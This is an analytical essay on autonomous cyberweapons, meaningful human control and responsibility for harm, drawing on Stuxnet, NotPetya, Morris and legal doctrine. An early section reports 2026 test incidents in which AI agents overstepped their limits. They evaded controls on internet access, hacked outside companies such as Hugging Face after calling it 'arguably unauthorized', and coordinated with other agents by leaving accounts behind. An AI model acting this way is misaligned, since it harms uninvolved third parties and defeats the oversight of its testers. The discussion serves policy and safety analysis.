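AISI's figures show that a short series of tests can easily miss rare misbehaviour. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in the same run out of 35. If Sol misbehaves in one run out of 35 on average, a reviewer who ran it ten times would have about a 75 per cent chance of seeing no misbehaviour. The reviewer would need more than 100 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

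This is only a rough illustration, because a single bad run gives little information about the true rate. The runs were also not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. A reviewer who tested one agent at a time would miss such behaviour.

### Whether the agents did what they were asked

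Several experts think that the word "rogue", which many headlines used, blames the software for human mistakes. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* quotes Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She points out that machine learning systems have long found shortcuts that achieve the stated goal in ways their designers did not want. In Stokel-Walker's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (2026), the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward takes the same view of the OpenAI incident, arguing that the agent was given a task and did it by cheating.

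The AISI case strongly supports this reading. The institute had given internet access to agents whose filters it had removed. It had misworded some of the instructions, which implied that the challenge had no solution within the intended limits. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the institute acknowledges in its technical report that nobody had "explicitly told" the agents what they were not allowed to do online. AISI had not thought this necessary because the developers had already trained the models to behave well.

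But the instructions do not fully explain the agents' behaviour. AISI found that in some runs an agent went out of bounds even though it had what it needed to solve the challenge properly. At OpenAI, the agents got around controls meant to keep them off the internet. One wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and then weighed this against the goal of finding a solution. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Stokel-Walker that hacking another company was "definitely on the list of not okay" ways to do the task.

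Hobbhahn also thinks the problem is stubborn, because it has appeared at several developers that have strong commercial reasons to prevent it. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed its own case, in which Claude got out of a test and breached three companies, according to a headline listed with Muncaster's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (2026).

Others blame the test setup more than the wording of the task. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI cybersecurity at Meta, thought OpenAI should probably have cut its test environment off from the outside world. Stephen Casper of Harvard was surprised that the company had apparently not been monitoring an agent's whole sequence of actions, which Casper thinks should be standard.

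All of these people may be partly right, since poor instructions and poor isolation gave the agents an opportunity that their training inclined them to take. For a weapon, though, Mitchell's reading is hardly more reassuring than Hobbhahn's. If an agent will use any means its instructions don't rule out, a commander has to anticipate and forbid every unacceptable one. Soldiers also get incomplete orders, but a commander can usually count on them to know not to shut down a water utility on the way. Writing down everything that normally goes without saying is at least as hard as writing good decision rules.

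Mitchell is more worried about people deliberately giving capable agents the tools and access to cause harm, as would happen with ECHOTRIBBLE.

### What tests can show about weapons

The July incidents cannot show how often a weapon would exceed its orders, because they involved particular models on particular tests and, in AISI's case, a small number of bad runs. An army would presumably write more careful instructions than a testing team that did not expect trouble, and would test them for longer. The agents were also looking for answers to a test, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how a model would handle the decision to destroy something. AISI could not establish when its agents were treating the people they contacted as real and when they were treating them as part of a fictional exercise.

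AISI stresses that it had removed the filters that are in place when the public uses these models. That is a fair reason not to draw conclusions about ordinary chatbots, but it doesn't justify dismissing the comparison with weapons, because the makers of a cyberweapon would almost certainly have to remove any filter that blocks cyberattacks. They would also want the weapon to be persistent, and persistence on hard tasks was one of the main causes of both incidents.

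The closest parallel is an agent given a task that has no solution. Intelligence about a target goes out of date, and the machine a weapon was built to attack may have been moved or replaced, or may never have been there. In that situation, Fast16 and Stuxnet would have done nothing. An AI agent may treat the missing target as an obstacle and look for it elsewhere, as OpenAI's agents looked for answers at other companies. A commander with bad intelligence is usually much better off if the weapon fails to work than if it keeps trying.

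Both organisations responded by tightening control over the agents' surroundings. AISI is restricting internet access and introducing monitoring that can block an action as it happens. OpenAI is isolating its test systems more strictly and spending more on software that reads the agents' reasoning. Ollie Whitehouse, the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Muncaster that detecting a problem after the fact "will not be enough".

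These measures are sensible for a laboratory, but they depend on the tester owning the computers. AISI could stop every run within an hour because the agents were on its own machines. The operator of a weapon in a foreign network does not have that control over the machines it runs on, and if the agent is designed to report as little as possible, a monitor has very little to read.

Investigations would also be harder. OpenAI could explain the July incident in detail because it had the agents' messages, actions and written reasoning. Such records are an advantage of AI agents over older software, which keeps at most a log of what it did. But an agent that deletes itself after the attack, as ECHOTRIBBLE's reportedly would, may leave its own commander without those records.

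## What meaningful human control requires, and whether design-time control is enough

Once a weapon is running where nobody can reach it, people control it only through decisions they made earlier, if at all. Whether that is enough depends on what meaningful human control requires, which people have disagreed about since the phrase first appeared.

### From a campaign phrase to a list of conditions

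The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper on British policy by the campaign group Article 36, which argued for a duty in international law to keep individual attacks under such control. Lena Trabucco, a legal researcher writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, lists the three elements of the original proposal. The people planning an attack need adequate information about the target area, the reasons for choosing the target and the weapon's effects. An operator must start the attack with a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for the outcome.

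Trabucco thinks the list adds little because the law of armed conflict already requires the information, a compulsory human action gives up the speed that makes autonomy attractive, and accountability comes after the attack, so it doesn't affect how the weapon behaves. The last objection is the weakest, because people who expect to answer for a weapon have a reason to test it properly, and that testing affects how the weapon behaves.

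In its *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013), Article 36 asked diplomats at what point control over a weapon stops being meaningful. The phrase "meaningful human control" was a major theme at the first CCW meeting on autonomous weapons, which 87 countries attended in May 2014. Austria, Croatia, Germany, Norway and Switzerland strongly supported human control over individual attacks, according to the Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous Weapon Systems International Law and Meaningful Human Control*.

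Some people shortened Article 36's phrase "meaningful human control over individual attacks" to "meaningful human control". UNIDIR's *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* pointed out that the shorter phrase could mean control over a whole weapon system or only over its critical functions. Article 36 (2016) later acknowledged that different groups used its wording in different ways. The missing words matter a great deal for software that copies itself, because a person who controls its release may have no say in which computers it attacks.

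The fullest early account came from Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. Heather Roff was a researcher at Oxford and Arizona State University, and Richard Moyes ran Article 36. They started from two premises. People broadly consider it unacceptable for a machine, including software, to apply force with no human control at all. And someone who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, without understanding the situation, is not in control in any real sense. They concluded that control depends on four things:

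- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent
- accurate information for the user about the outcome sought, the technology and the context
- timely human action, and the potential for timely intervention
- accountability to a certain standard

Roff and Moyes wanted people to build these conditions in before, during and after the use of a weapon. They did not say how much of each is enough, which they regarded as a political choice. The condition about intervention is also loose, because "timely" could mean anything from picoseconds to days, and another system or process could intervene instead of a person. On that reading, Stuxnet's first sabotage routine had a form of intervention built in, since it monitored the centrifuges so that it could stop before they all failed at once.

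Critics have complained about this vagueness from the beginning. Ekelhof (2019), in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons*, wrote that nobody knows what meaningful human control means in practice. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, see some value in its "constructive ambiguity", because it lets governments that disagree about autonomous weapons discuss them in the same terms. That helps in diplomacy, but it doesn't help an engineer who has to build a weapon to the standard.

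The UN's expert group now prefers the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control" to "meaningful human control". Wood (2026), who defends some uses of autonomous weapons, suggests that some states had come to find the older phrase too political. The new phrase is no more precise, since somebody still has to decide what is appropriate in each context.

### A human judgement for each attack

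The strictest account, from Article 36, requires people to make legal decisions and engage in deliberative moral reasoning about each attack. Article 36 wants states to prohibit any weapon that does not allow this.

Roff and Moyes base a legal argument for human control on Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which places the duty to protect civilians on those who "plan or decide upon an attack". They infer that people must judge each attack individually. In their view, a general who approves a whole campaign has not judged the attacks within it, so a weapon may not go from one attack to the next unless a person orders it to. Otherwise, they fear, states will stretch the word "attack" to cover more places and longer periods, until the commander knows almost nothing about where the force will land.

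Nobody has defined an attack in practical terms. One attack can involve several uses of force against several objects, and it is unclear how far apart the uses of force can be. This matters for Stuxnet, whose second routine disturbed the motors at Natanz and then did so again about 27 days later. If the whole sabotage was one attack, the president who authorised it had judged it, but if each disturbance was a separate attack, the software began the later one without an order.

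Wood calls this account a "ban in disguise". Its condition for using weapons that select and attack targets without human contact forbids all such weapons, because they can't get a new human judgement for each attack. The condition would also forbid anti-missile systems that few people object to, and cyber defences that have to act before a person could respond.

In *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control*, campaigners at Human Rights Watch and the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic state openly that only a prohibition can guarantee control over individual attacks. Roff has since argued, in an article for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, that the earliest version of meaningful human control did not require physical control over the weapon, and that human control means the processes and rules people create for conducting war.

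Roff's later explanation fits the 2016 paper if the rule about new orders is read narrowly. A weapon built for one attack on one known target could meet the rule, even with nobody in contact with it, because a person has judged that attack, while a weapon that looks for further targets could not. This is a reasonable place to draw the line, but whether a weapon meets the rule then depends on how much a state includes in "one attack".

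### Control spread over the targeting process

Ekelhof approached the problem by looking at crewed aircraft. In a case study for the ICRC's blog, a fighter pilot sets out to bomb an enemy position. A team that includes a lawyer has already reviewed the target, and someone has loaded its details into the aircraft's systems. Bad weather hides the target, so the pilot relies on the aircraft's computer, the bomb's guidance and the earlier review. Even in this ordinary attack, the pilot gathers no intelligence and makes no legal analysis.

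Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, quotes Ekelhof's conclusion that it is better to analyse such attacks by recognising "the distributed nature of control in military decision-making". Each person in a group makes part of the decision, so the group controls the whole attack but no single person does.

This accurately describes modern warfare and explains why a cyberweapon's designer matters as much as its operator. It is less useful as a standard, because it helps identify where control is exercised but not how much is enough, and almost any military operation involves some planning process.

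The Dutch government proposed a "wider loop", in which commanders satisfy the requirement for meaningful human control at the planning stage. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept this for targets that people know to exist and can map with reasonable certainty. For other targets, they object that the proposal would allow a weapon unlimited autonomy after release, even if the conditions that justified the release have changed. The state would still have a duty of care toward civilians but could not act on it.

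Distributed control also works only if people pass on what they know. Ekelhof's pilot can rely on the lawyer because both belong to an organisation that connects their work. If Sanger's sources were right about Stuxnet, the president's advisers could not tell him whether an ally had changed the code. In that case, the groups involved did not together control the weapon, even if each controlled its own part.

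### Tracking and tracing

In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offered an account of meaningful human control that doesn't depend on where the people are. They adapted it from a theory of moral responsibility based on "guidance control". Devitt (2021) explains in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* that people have guidance control over an action if they can reason it through beforehand, can change their minds for ethical reasons, and decide by their own thinking, without coercion or manipulation.

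Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended this to people who act through machines, and set two conditions, tracking and tracing, which Wood quotes. Tracking requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. These include plain facts, such as whether an object is a tank. Tracing requires that the system's actions lead back to at least one person with a proper moral understanding of them. That person must understand what the system can do and their own role in using it.

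Suppose a weapon is programmed to disable a server in an enemy headquarters, and the server now also holds a hospital's patient records. Those records are a reason not to disable it. If the weapon can't respond to them, it fails the tracking condition. It also fails the tracing condition if nobody who released it realised it would miss them.

Neither condition requires a person to be in contact with the weapon, so design-time control could in principle be enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven nevertheless concluded that autonomous weapons would fail the tracking condition, because they could not follow the reasoning that international law requires and were too inflexible to adjust to morally important changes around them.

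Wood replies that we control many things that don't track anybody's moral reasons. In Wood's example, the owner of an office thermostat forgets to turn up the heat for a meeting, although a colleague who is coming gets ill in the cold. The thermostat does not respond to the colleague's needs, but the owner still controls it and is responsible for the failure. Similarly, a person who fires a gun blindly into the air controls the gun, even though they are using it criminally. Wood adds that international law has never required a weapon to track reasons.

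Wood is right that a user can still control a tool that lacks information about its effects. But the thermostat example is convincing largely because the owner knew about the colleague and could have remembered. If the same thermostat heated a building full of strangers, the owner would still control the setting, but not whether it made anyone ill. Control over such harm is what matters for a weapon that spreads through other people's networks.

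### Judgement embedded in advance

If people can exercise control through earlier decisions, somebody has to identify those decisions. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* assigns them to designers, commanders and operators. Designers choose the training data and the interface, commanders set the limits of a mission, and operators guide, observe and terminate. Operators may have the least control, because they work within the choices designers and commanders have already made. The article therefore recommends that states specify who exercises judgement, when and where, instead of giving vague assurances. It also warns that no testing can predict every outcome.

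Wood makes the most developed argument for control in advance. Wood borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules a weapon follows, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out, and argues that people need to be only in the policy loop. Wood imagines an anti-tank weapon that can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. A commander who knows this can keep it away from farms and building sites, or use it at night, when civilians are unlikely to be driving heavy machinery. These restrictions remove most of the situations in which the weapon would mistake a bulldozer for a tank, even though it still can't tell them apart.

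Each such limit narrows the set of things the weapon might do, until the weapon becomes what Wood calls an extension of the user's will. Wood contrasts this with systems onto which people offload their will. An officer who approves every target a computer recommends, trusting it over their own judgement, is in the loop but no longer decides anything. Wood's argument also requires competent users, who know the weapon well enough to reasonably foresee what it will do.

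The limits in Wood's examples are mostly physical, and they don't transfer easily to software. A drone with a range of five miles will not attack a city fifty miles away, whatever is wrong with its programming. NotPetya had no such physical limit, and it reached Tasmania within hours. The limits on a cyberweapon are usually software too, such as Stuxnet's stop date, and a designer can get them wrong, as Morris did when he set his exception at one in seven. A network with no outside connection does confine a weapon physically, but only if nobody carries the software out on a laptop.

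Amoroso and Tamburrini call control through such limits "boxed autonomy", and they are much more sceptical of it. They rank human control on five levels:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects a target and a person has to approve it.
4. A program selects and attacks while a person supervises and can stop it.
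5. A program selects and attacks according to goals people set beforehand, with no further human involvement.

They would make the first two levels the default and allow lower ones only where states had agreed on an exception. They consider the fifth level incompatible with meaningful human control unless people restrict the time and area tightly enough that each targeting decision reliably traces back to a person. Several missiles fired at a single line of tanks would meet that condition, but the British Brimstone missile would not when used in the mode in which it searches an area for targets by itself. Britain's air force found that mode incompatible with its rules in Afghanistan and asked for a version that let a person pick the target.

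Wood and these critics agree that limits set in advance can amount to control, but they disagree about how narrow those limits must be. Stuxnet's attack on Natanz would fit within very narrow limits, since the weapon had a single target that its makers knew in detail, but its spread through other networks on the way there would not.

Devitt's *Meaningful Human Command* proposes exercising control in advance through a document called an advance control directive. It would describe the weapon, the conditions it should expect, the missions it may carry out, the commander's goals and tolerance for risk, who is responsible for each function, and the records it must keep for review. The commander who signs it would need to know the weapon intimately, while more senior leaders would need a good summary of its main decision points. Devitt lists autonomous counter-cyber operations among the less controversial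 uses.

Devitt takes a condition from medicine, where a patient's consent is valid only if the patient was properly informed. A commander who signs a directive based on partial or misleading information would not be morally responsible for what follows. By that test, nobody could have signed a valid directive for one version of Stuxnet, because the president's advisers could not say who had written it.

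Advance care directives in medicine are a discouraging precedent for design-time control. Devitt cites extensive evidence that they fail to influence the outcomes that matter, because a patient's condition changes quickly and no conversation can cover every possibility beforehand. Devitt answers that people can limit a machine's functions, and that a machine, unlike a patient, will not change its mind. But medical directives also fail because circumstances change, and a weapon with fixed instructions will keep following them when they no longer fit.

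### Whether control is the right question

Eric Talbot Jensen, a law professor at Brigham Young University, argues that fixating on the amount of human control distracts from whether a weapon can select and attack targets in compliance with the law of armed conflict. Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, had already made a similar point in 2019, when he said that human control should not be "an end in itself". Jensen thinks the legal standard should be the best possible application of the rules, whether a person or a machine applies them.

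The argument has force, because if software spared civilians more reliably than people do, requiring a person to decide would lead to more civilian deaths. The crew of the USS Vincennes showed how badly people can decide under stress. But the argument assumes that software can apply rules that even lawyers find hard to apply. Jensen leaves that problem to future technology and weapons reviews, and accepts that states are not allowed to use a weapon that can't apply the rules.

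Jensen also ends up asking for much of what human control was supposed to provide. An autonomous cyberweapon must be able to cancel or suspend an attack, using evidence that it finds or that someone sends it. *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, written by a group of experts, says that those running a cyber operation need to know what is happening throughout, not only while preparing it, and Jensen agrees. Stuxnet's operators could neither see most of what it did at Natanz nor send it new evidence there. It could stop only on evidence its designers had taught it to recognise, so its ability to stop depended on what they had foreseen.

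### How the accounts judge three weapons

The accounts conflict most clearly when applied to particular weapons. The AI agent in the table is hypothetical, but similar to what the ECHOTRIBBLE documents describe. People give it a target and a set of permissions, and it then works out its own route without human contact.

| What control requires | Stuxnet | NotPetya | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human judgement for each attack | Met only if the whole sabotage was one attack | Not met, because nobody judged each victim | Met only if it attacks nothing except the target a person chose |
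| Control across the targeting process | Mostly met for the damage | Unclear, because the attackers planned it but showed no restraint | Could be met on paper, through tests and approvals |
| Tracking | Met for the damage while the plant stayed the same, but not for the spread | Not met | Possibly better than any fixed rule, but unreliable |
| Tracing | Probably met for the damage | Unknown | Doubtful, because nobody can fully explain how it will choose |
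| Competent limits set in advance | Met for the damage, doubtful for the spread | Depends on what its makers foresaw | Met only if it can't get around the limits |
| Compliance with the law, whoever decides | The damage was carefully targeted | Indiscriminate | Depends on evidence that nobody has published |

It makes little sense to ask whether Stuxnet as a whole was under human control, because its narrow rule for causing damage and its loose rule for spreading lead to different answers.

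NotPetya does badly on nearly every account of meaningful human control, but on Wood's the verdict depends on whether its makers foresaw how far it would spread. If they knew it would spread abroad and did not care, they were like the person firing into the air, in control of the weapon and using it criminally. If they honestly misjudged the spread, they lacked the competence Wood requires, so they were not in control. On Wood's account, then, callous makers have more control than makers who misjudge the spread. This isn't absurd, since a murderer also controls the knife, but it means that control in Wood's sense does not by itself protect bystanders. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven avoid this result by requiring the weapon to respond to moral reasons, not just to its owner's wishes.

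An AI agent could do better than Stuxnet at tracking, because it might recognise a reason to stop that no designer had listed. But the OpenAI incident showed that an agent can recognise a reason without acting on it. Tracing is harder still, because nobody can read an agent's choices beforehand as they could read Stuxnet's trigger conditions. Replacing fixed rules with a model may therefore make a weapon more responsive to human reasons but leave nobody who understands what it will do.

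### A score for human control

Nayak and colleagues try to settle such disputes with arithmetic. They score a weapon from 0 to 1 on how well the state using it understands it, how well the state can predict its targets, whether anyone can override it, how much time there is to intervene, and whether anyone can audit its actions afterwards. They then combine the scores:

Control = 0.25 × Understand + 0.25 × Predict + 0.30 × Override + 0.10 × Time + 0.10 × Audit

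Stuxnet scores 0.60, 0.55, 0.29, 0.35 and 0.30, in that order. The weighted total is 0.150 + 0.1375 + 0.087 + 0.035 + 0.030 = 0.4395, or about 0.44, far below the threshold of 0.875. NotPetya's total is 0.23, and all eleven real operations in the study fail to meet the threshold.

These numbers are less exact than they look. Nayak and colleagues call the weights illustrative and have not yet asked a panel of experts to set them. The threshold also rests on the assumptions that the most civilian-looking target has an 85 per cent chance of being civilian and that the military gain must be at least 15 times the harm, a ratio no court has adopted. When three copies of a language model applied the scale independently, they rated all eleven operations even lower. In their ratings, the one imaginary system that had passed scored 0.80 to 0.82, below the threshold.

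Adding the scores lets a strong result on one measure make up for a weak one on another. A weapon with 0.60 for override and perfect scores on everything else would get 0.88 overall and pass. Nayak and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and require a separate check of each score, which this weapon would fail because override has to reach about 0.93.

NotPetya's override score is also inconsistent with the paper's own scale, which gives 0 where no abort path exists. The paper states that NotPetya had no built-in abort, yet gives it 0.29, the same as Stuxnet, without explanation. A 0 would lower its total from 0.23 to 0.14 and move it from seventh place to last among the eleven. NotPetya fails either way, but such an error would matter for a weapon near the threshold.

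The formula also limits how much design-time control can count. A weapon with no abort can score at most 0.70, however well its makers understood and tested it, so it can't reach 0.875. That may be the right result for most weapons, but it follows from weights the researchers chose, so it isn't evidence that design-time control is never enough.

### When an earlier judgement still counts as control

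The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, whom Amoroso and Tamburrini quote, offers a more useful test. Commanders control whether an outcome occurs if they can give an order that leads to it in all relevantly similar situations, and if it does not occur when they don't give that order. A commander can pass this test without anyone watching the weapon, but the result must not depend on circumstances the commander knew nothing about.

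Stuxnet's spread fails this test, judging by the historical record. The attackers infected Behpajooh twice in 2010 with almost identical versions of the worm, but only the first infection started a worldwide outbreak. Unless the recovered samples are misleading, the attackers did not control how far the worm spread.

Tests on real centrifuges gave the designers good reason to expect that the software would disturb the motors whenever it found the right equipment, but they had less control over how many centrifuges would break.

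A judgement made at design time can count as meaningful human control even if people have not foreseen every event, since no weapon has ever met that standard. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, whom Jensen quotes, point out that people have lacked a perfect live view of their targets since at least the invention of the catapult, and that nobody can call back a thrown rock. But a rock lands within seconds, and the thrower can see roughly what it might hit. The equivalent for a cyberweapon is that people have considered the worst it could do and judged that acceptable, and that it cannot do anything they have not considered.

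Stuxnet came close to meeting this condition because its rule for damage kept it from harming computers without the right equipment, whereas NotPetya damaged whatever it reached. The condition is hardest to meet for an AI agent. OpenAI's agents found a way onto the internet even though OpenAI had not allowed them access. An agent's permissions are therefore a poor guide to the worst it could do, and in a foreign network the attacker doesn't own the equipment that would enforce a stricter limit.

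A judgement made in advance also goes out of date. Devitt compares control over a weapon to an archer's control over an arrow, which weakens as more time and uncertainty separate the decision from the result. Roff and Moyes similarly require a person to start the technology while the information behind the decision is still relevant. How long it stays relevant depends on what it describes. The equipment in an enrichment plant may stay the same for months, but a network can change within the hour. Stuxnet's description of its target could therefore still be accurate long after its designers' information about the surrounding networks was outdated.

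A sensible expiry date would be based on whichever important fact changes fastest. Stuxnet was set to stop spreading more than two years after Symantec's newest sample was built, but copies already on the controllers at the Natanz plant could keep running after that. By then the designers' judgement about the plant might have been out of date, and the software had no way to detect this.

The remaining condition concerns who made the judgement. A designer may know that a weapon can't distinguish two kinds of equipment but have no authority to accept the risk, while the commander who has that authority may never hear about the problem. In that case nobody has judged the risk, even though the organisation as a whole had both the knowledge and the authority to do so. A directive like Devitt's would help by requiring someone to write the problem down and someone else to sign for it.

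With an AI agent, the knowledge may not exist anywhere in the chain of command. A company trains the model, perhaps years before anyone thinks of the operation and without knowing that an army will use it. The army's engineers add tools and instructions, and test how the model behaves with them. The commander picks the target. Each of them can explain their own decision, but none of them has judged what the agent should do in a situation the tests didn't cover.

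## Who is responsible when no person chose the effect

An AI agent of this kind could therefore shut down a hospital that nobody chose to attack. Philosophers call it a responsibility gap when a weapon does harm and no person can fairly be held responsible. They disagree about whether such gaps exist.

The word "responsible" also has both moral and legal meanings. Moral blame depends on what a person knew and could have done differently. Under legal attribution, an officer's act may count as the state's, so the state may have to answer for it even if no minister wanted it. A state can be to blame for an attack, and legally liable for it, even if nobody can prove in court that it was behind the attack.

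### Whether responsibility can go missing

The argument that no one may be responsible for what a machine does goes back to Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). Matthias starts from the premise that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires that they know the relevant facts, are free to decide, and have other courses of action open to them. The maker of an ordinary machine passes control to the operator by specifying in the manual what the machine will do. The operator is then responsible for the result if the machine behaves as described, and the maker is responsible if it doesn't.

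A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory upsets this arrangement. In one of Matthias's examples, the lifts in an office building adjust themselves to the traffic and one day leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting, at considerable cost. The manufacturer could not have predicted this because the lifts had changed their own settings since installation. Matthias adds that more careful programming will not remove such errors, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make them. Matthias doesn't think society can give up such machines, and concludes that we need a moral and legal way to deal with the gap.

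The philosopher Robert Sparrow draws a stronger conclusion about weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007), adding the premise that a war can be just only if someone can answer for the deaths it causes. In his view, killing people without accepting that responsibility is treating them like vermin. He imagines an aircraft run by a sophisticated AI that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, and asks who should be put on trial.

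The programmers may have warned the army about the risk, and they could neither predict nor control what the machine would choose. Sparrow compares them to parents, who are not responsible for what their children do once the children have left their care. The commander did not control the choice either. Punishing the machine makes no sense unless it can suffer. An army could hold the commander responsible anyway, but Sparrow thinks that would be unfair. His closest comparison is with child soldiers, who make enough of their own decisions that their commanders don't fully control them, but are too young to be held responsible for what they do.

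Robillard (2017) argues in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong* that a machine cannot make genuine decisions without being responsible for them. The essay draws on a longer paper, *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017), which calls that combination incoherent. In Robillard's view, if the machine is a moral agent, it bears responsibility itself and may also have rights. If it isn't, its choices are decisions its makers and users made earlier. Each of them is responsible for the harm to the extent that they knew or should have known about it and could have acted otherwise. If no rational person could have foreseen the harm, it was an accident, morally no different from any other unforeseeable weapon malfunction.

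Robillard argues that it makes no moral difference whether people put a decision procedure into software or into an office building full of workers. *What's So Bad About Killer Robots?* (2018) likewise describes autonomous weapons as carrying out their programmers' targeting decisions.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Matthias and Sparrow both make an exception for simpler machines. Matthias holds that a programmer who writes every statement can explain the whole program and answers for its errors. Sparrow thinks that weapons that only act without immediate human control raise no new moral question. If such a weapon is sometimes unpredictable, using it is like firing long-range artillery, where the officer accepts the risk of a stray shell. All three philosophers could therefore hold people responsible for what Stuxnet did to the centrifuges. They could probably also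 hold its designers responsible for its spread, since the designers wrote the rule that let it reach other companies, even though they did not know which ones it would reach.

Learned behaviour deserves a different answer, though not the one Matthias gives. Somebody chose to release the system without knowing what it would do, and that decision was within their control, even though nobody chose what it did in the particular case. A person who lets a badly trained dog loose in a playground deserves blame if it bites a child, although they didn't choose which one. Similarly, a weapon's user can be responsible for its misses even if it hits the right target more often than artillery does. Sparrow calls it peculiar to treat a "smart" weapon like a dumb one in this way, and it may be. The user is to blame for taking the risk, which is usually less serious than choosing to attack a hospital.

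What people could have foreseen also changes over time. Now that OpenAI and AISI have published accounts of agents that went beyond their tests, a commander can hardly claim to be surprised if an agent leaves its assigned network, even though nobody could have predicted which company it would break into.

Robillard's argument also has a weakness. People foresee less when they test less, so a careless designer can make almost any harm look like an accident. The argument therefore has to rely mostly on what people should have known, a standard that is hard to apply to a long chain of people. A reader who commented on Robillard's essay objected that responsibility might never vanish in principle but still be impossible to assign in practice, because each person's connection to the outcome is so weak. That objection fits an AI agent well, because its trainers, engineers and commander might each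 know one fact that looks harmless without the others.

### The designer: United States v. Morris

In 1991, American judges had to decide whether a designer was guilty when his software did damage he did not intend. Robert Tappan Morris's worm had crashed computers because he misjudged how often it would copy itself. He was charged under a provision of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 that covered anyone who intentionally accessed certain computers without authorisation and thereby damaged information or kept others from using it, causing a loss of at least $1,000 in a year.

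Morris argued that the government had to prove that he intended to cause the loss as well as to enter the computers. The government replied that the word "intentionally" applied only to the access, and pointed to a comma that separated the two parts of the provision. The Second Circuit did not think the comma settled the matter, so it looked at how Congress had changed the text. The 1984 version required knowledge for both the access and the damage, but the 1986 version mentioned intent only once, next to the access.

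The purpose of the change supported the same reading, since Congress had wanted to protect people who accessed someone else's files by mistake. A House committee had described the new offence as "malicious damage", which gave Morris some support, but the judges considered this too isolated to outweigh the law's wording and purpose, and upheld his conviction. His sentence was three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

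The ruling is close to Robillard's view. Morris chose to break into other people's computers, so he had to answer for what followed, including the part he had tried to prevent. But the ruling doesn't settle wartime cases, partly because the judges were only interpreting the wording of one American statute, which Congress has since rewritten. The later text in Open Casebook's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA)* makes it an offence to knowingly transmit a program and intentionally cause damage with it. Separate offences cover break-ins that cause damage recklessly or unintentionally. The act also exempts lawfully authorised work by American intelligence agencies.

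A deeper difference is that Morris's guilt depended on the break-in. In an armed conflict, soldiers may lawfully break into an enemy's military computers and destroy what they find, so a war crimes court would instead ask whom they attacked and what they knew about the target. Morris was also the designer, commander and operator, whereas in an army, the person who misjudges how fast a weapon copies itself may never meet the person who orders its release.

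### The commander: software as a subordinate

In international criminal law, the doctrine of command responsibility can make commanders guilty of crimes they did not commit themselves. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), commanders are guilty if they knew or should have known that forces under their control were committing crimes or about to do so, and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. Buchan and Tsagourias propose applying this doctrine to the weapon itself, as if the software were a soldier, because a commander who releases a weapon that picks its own targets in changing surroundings may neither intend nor know about the crime that results.

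Some writers point out that soldiers also make their own decisions, within a system of orders, training, supervision and correction, and that a similar system surrounds a cyberweapon. The commander's responsibility depends on effective control, meaning the real ability to prevent or punish crimes. With software, that control depends on choices such as built-in limits on targets and time, live monitoring, and a way to abort the operation.

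Under this proposal, commanders could not excuse themselves by saying they didn't understand the technology, and they would have to question what the weapon reported. If the weapon had mistaken a civilian network for a military one in an exercise, or a security company had published evidence that it behaved erratically, they should have known about the danger.

The duties would also continue after release. If a commander learned that a weapon inside a closed network was about to cause harm that would amount to a crime, and could no longer reach the weapon, the commander might have to warn the enemy that it was there. An officer who took over the command and found a dormant weapon left by a predecessor would have to try to stop it.

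Programmers would rarely be liable. Those in the chain of command support the commander and don't decide when or whom to attack. A programmer outside it could count as a second commander, but only in the very exceptional case where the programmer fixes how the weapon will behave in each scenario and the commander relies on that without question. This case may not be exceptional for a made-to-order cyberweapon, because its designers write the target into it.

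Treating software as a subordinate is difficult because the statute speaks of crimes committed by "forces", and a crime normally requires a guilty mind. Buchan and Tsagourias accept that software lacks one as a moral matter, but argue that an outwardly criminal act, such as an attack on a civilian network, is enough to trigger the commander's duty. Software also cannot be punished, so they interpret the duty to repress crimes as a duty to hold the weapon back by repairing or withdrawing it.

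A more serious objection is that the proposal lowers the level of fault required for a conviction. An officer who carelessly fires a missile at a hospital, honestly believing it is a barracks, is not guilty of intentionally attacking civilians. If software counts as a subordinate, an officer who makes the same careless mistake when releasing a cyberweapon could be guilty, because "should have known" is a negligence standard. Punishing the negligent use of weapons may be justified, but it would be strange to punish it only when the weapon is autonomous.

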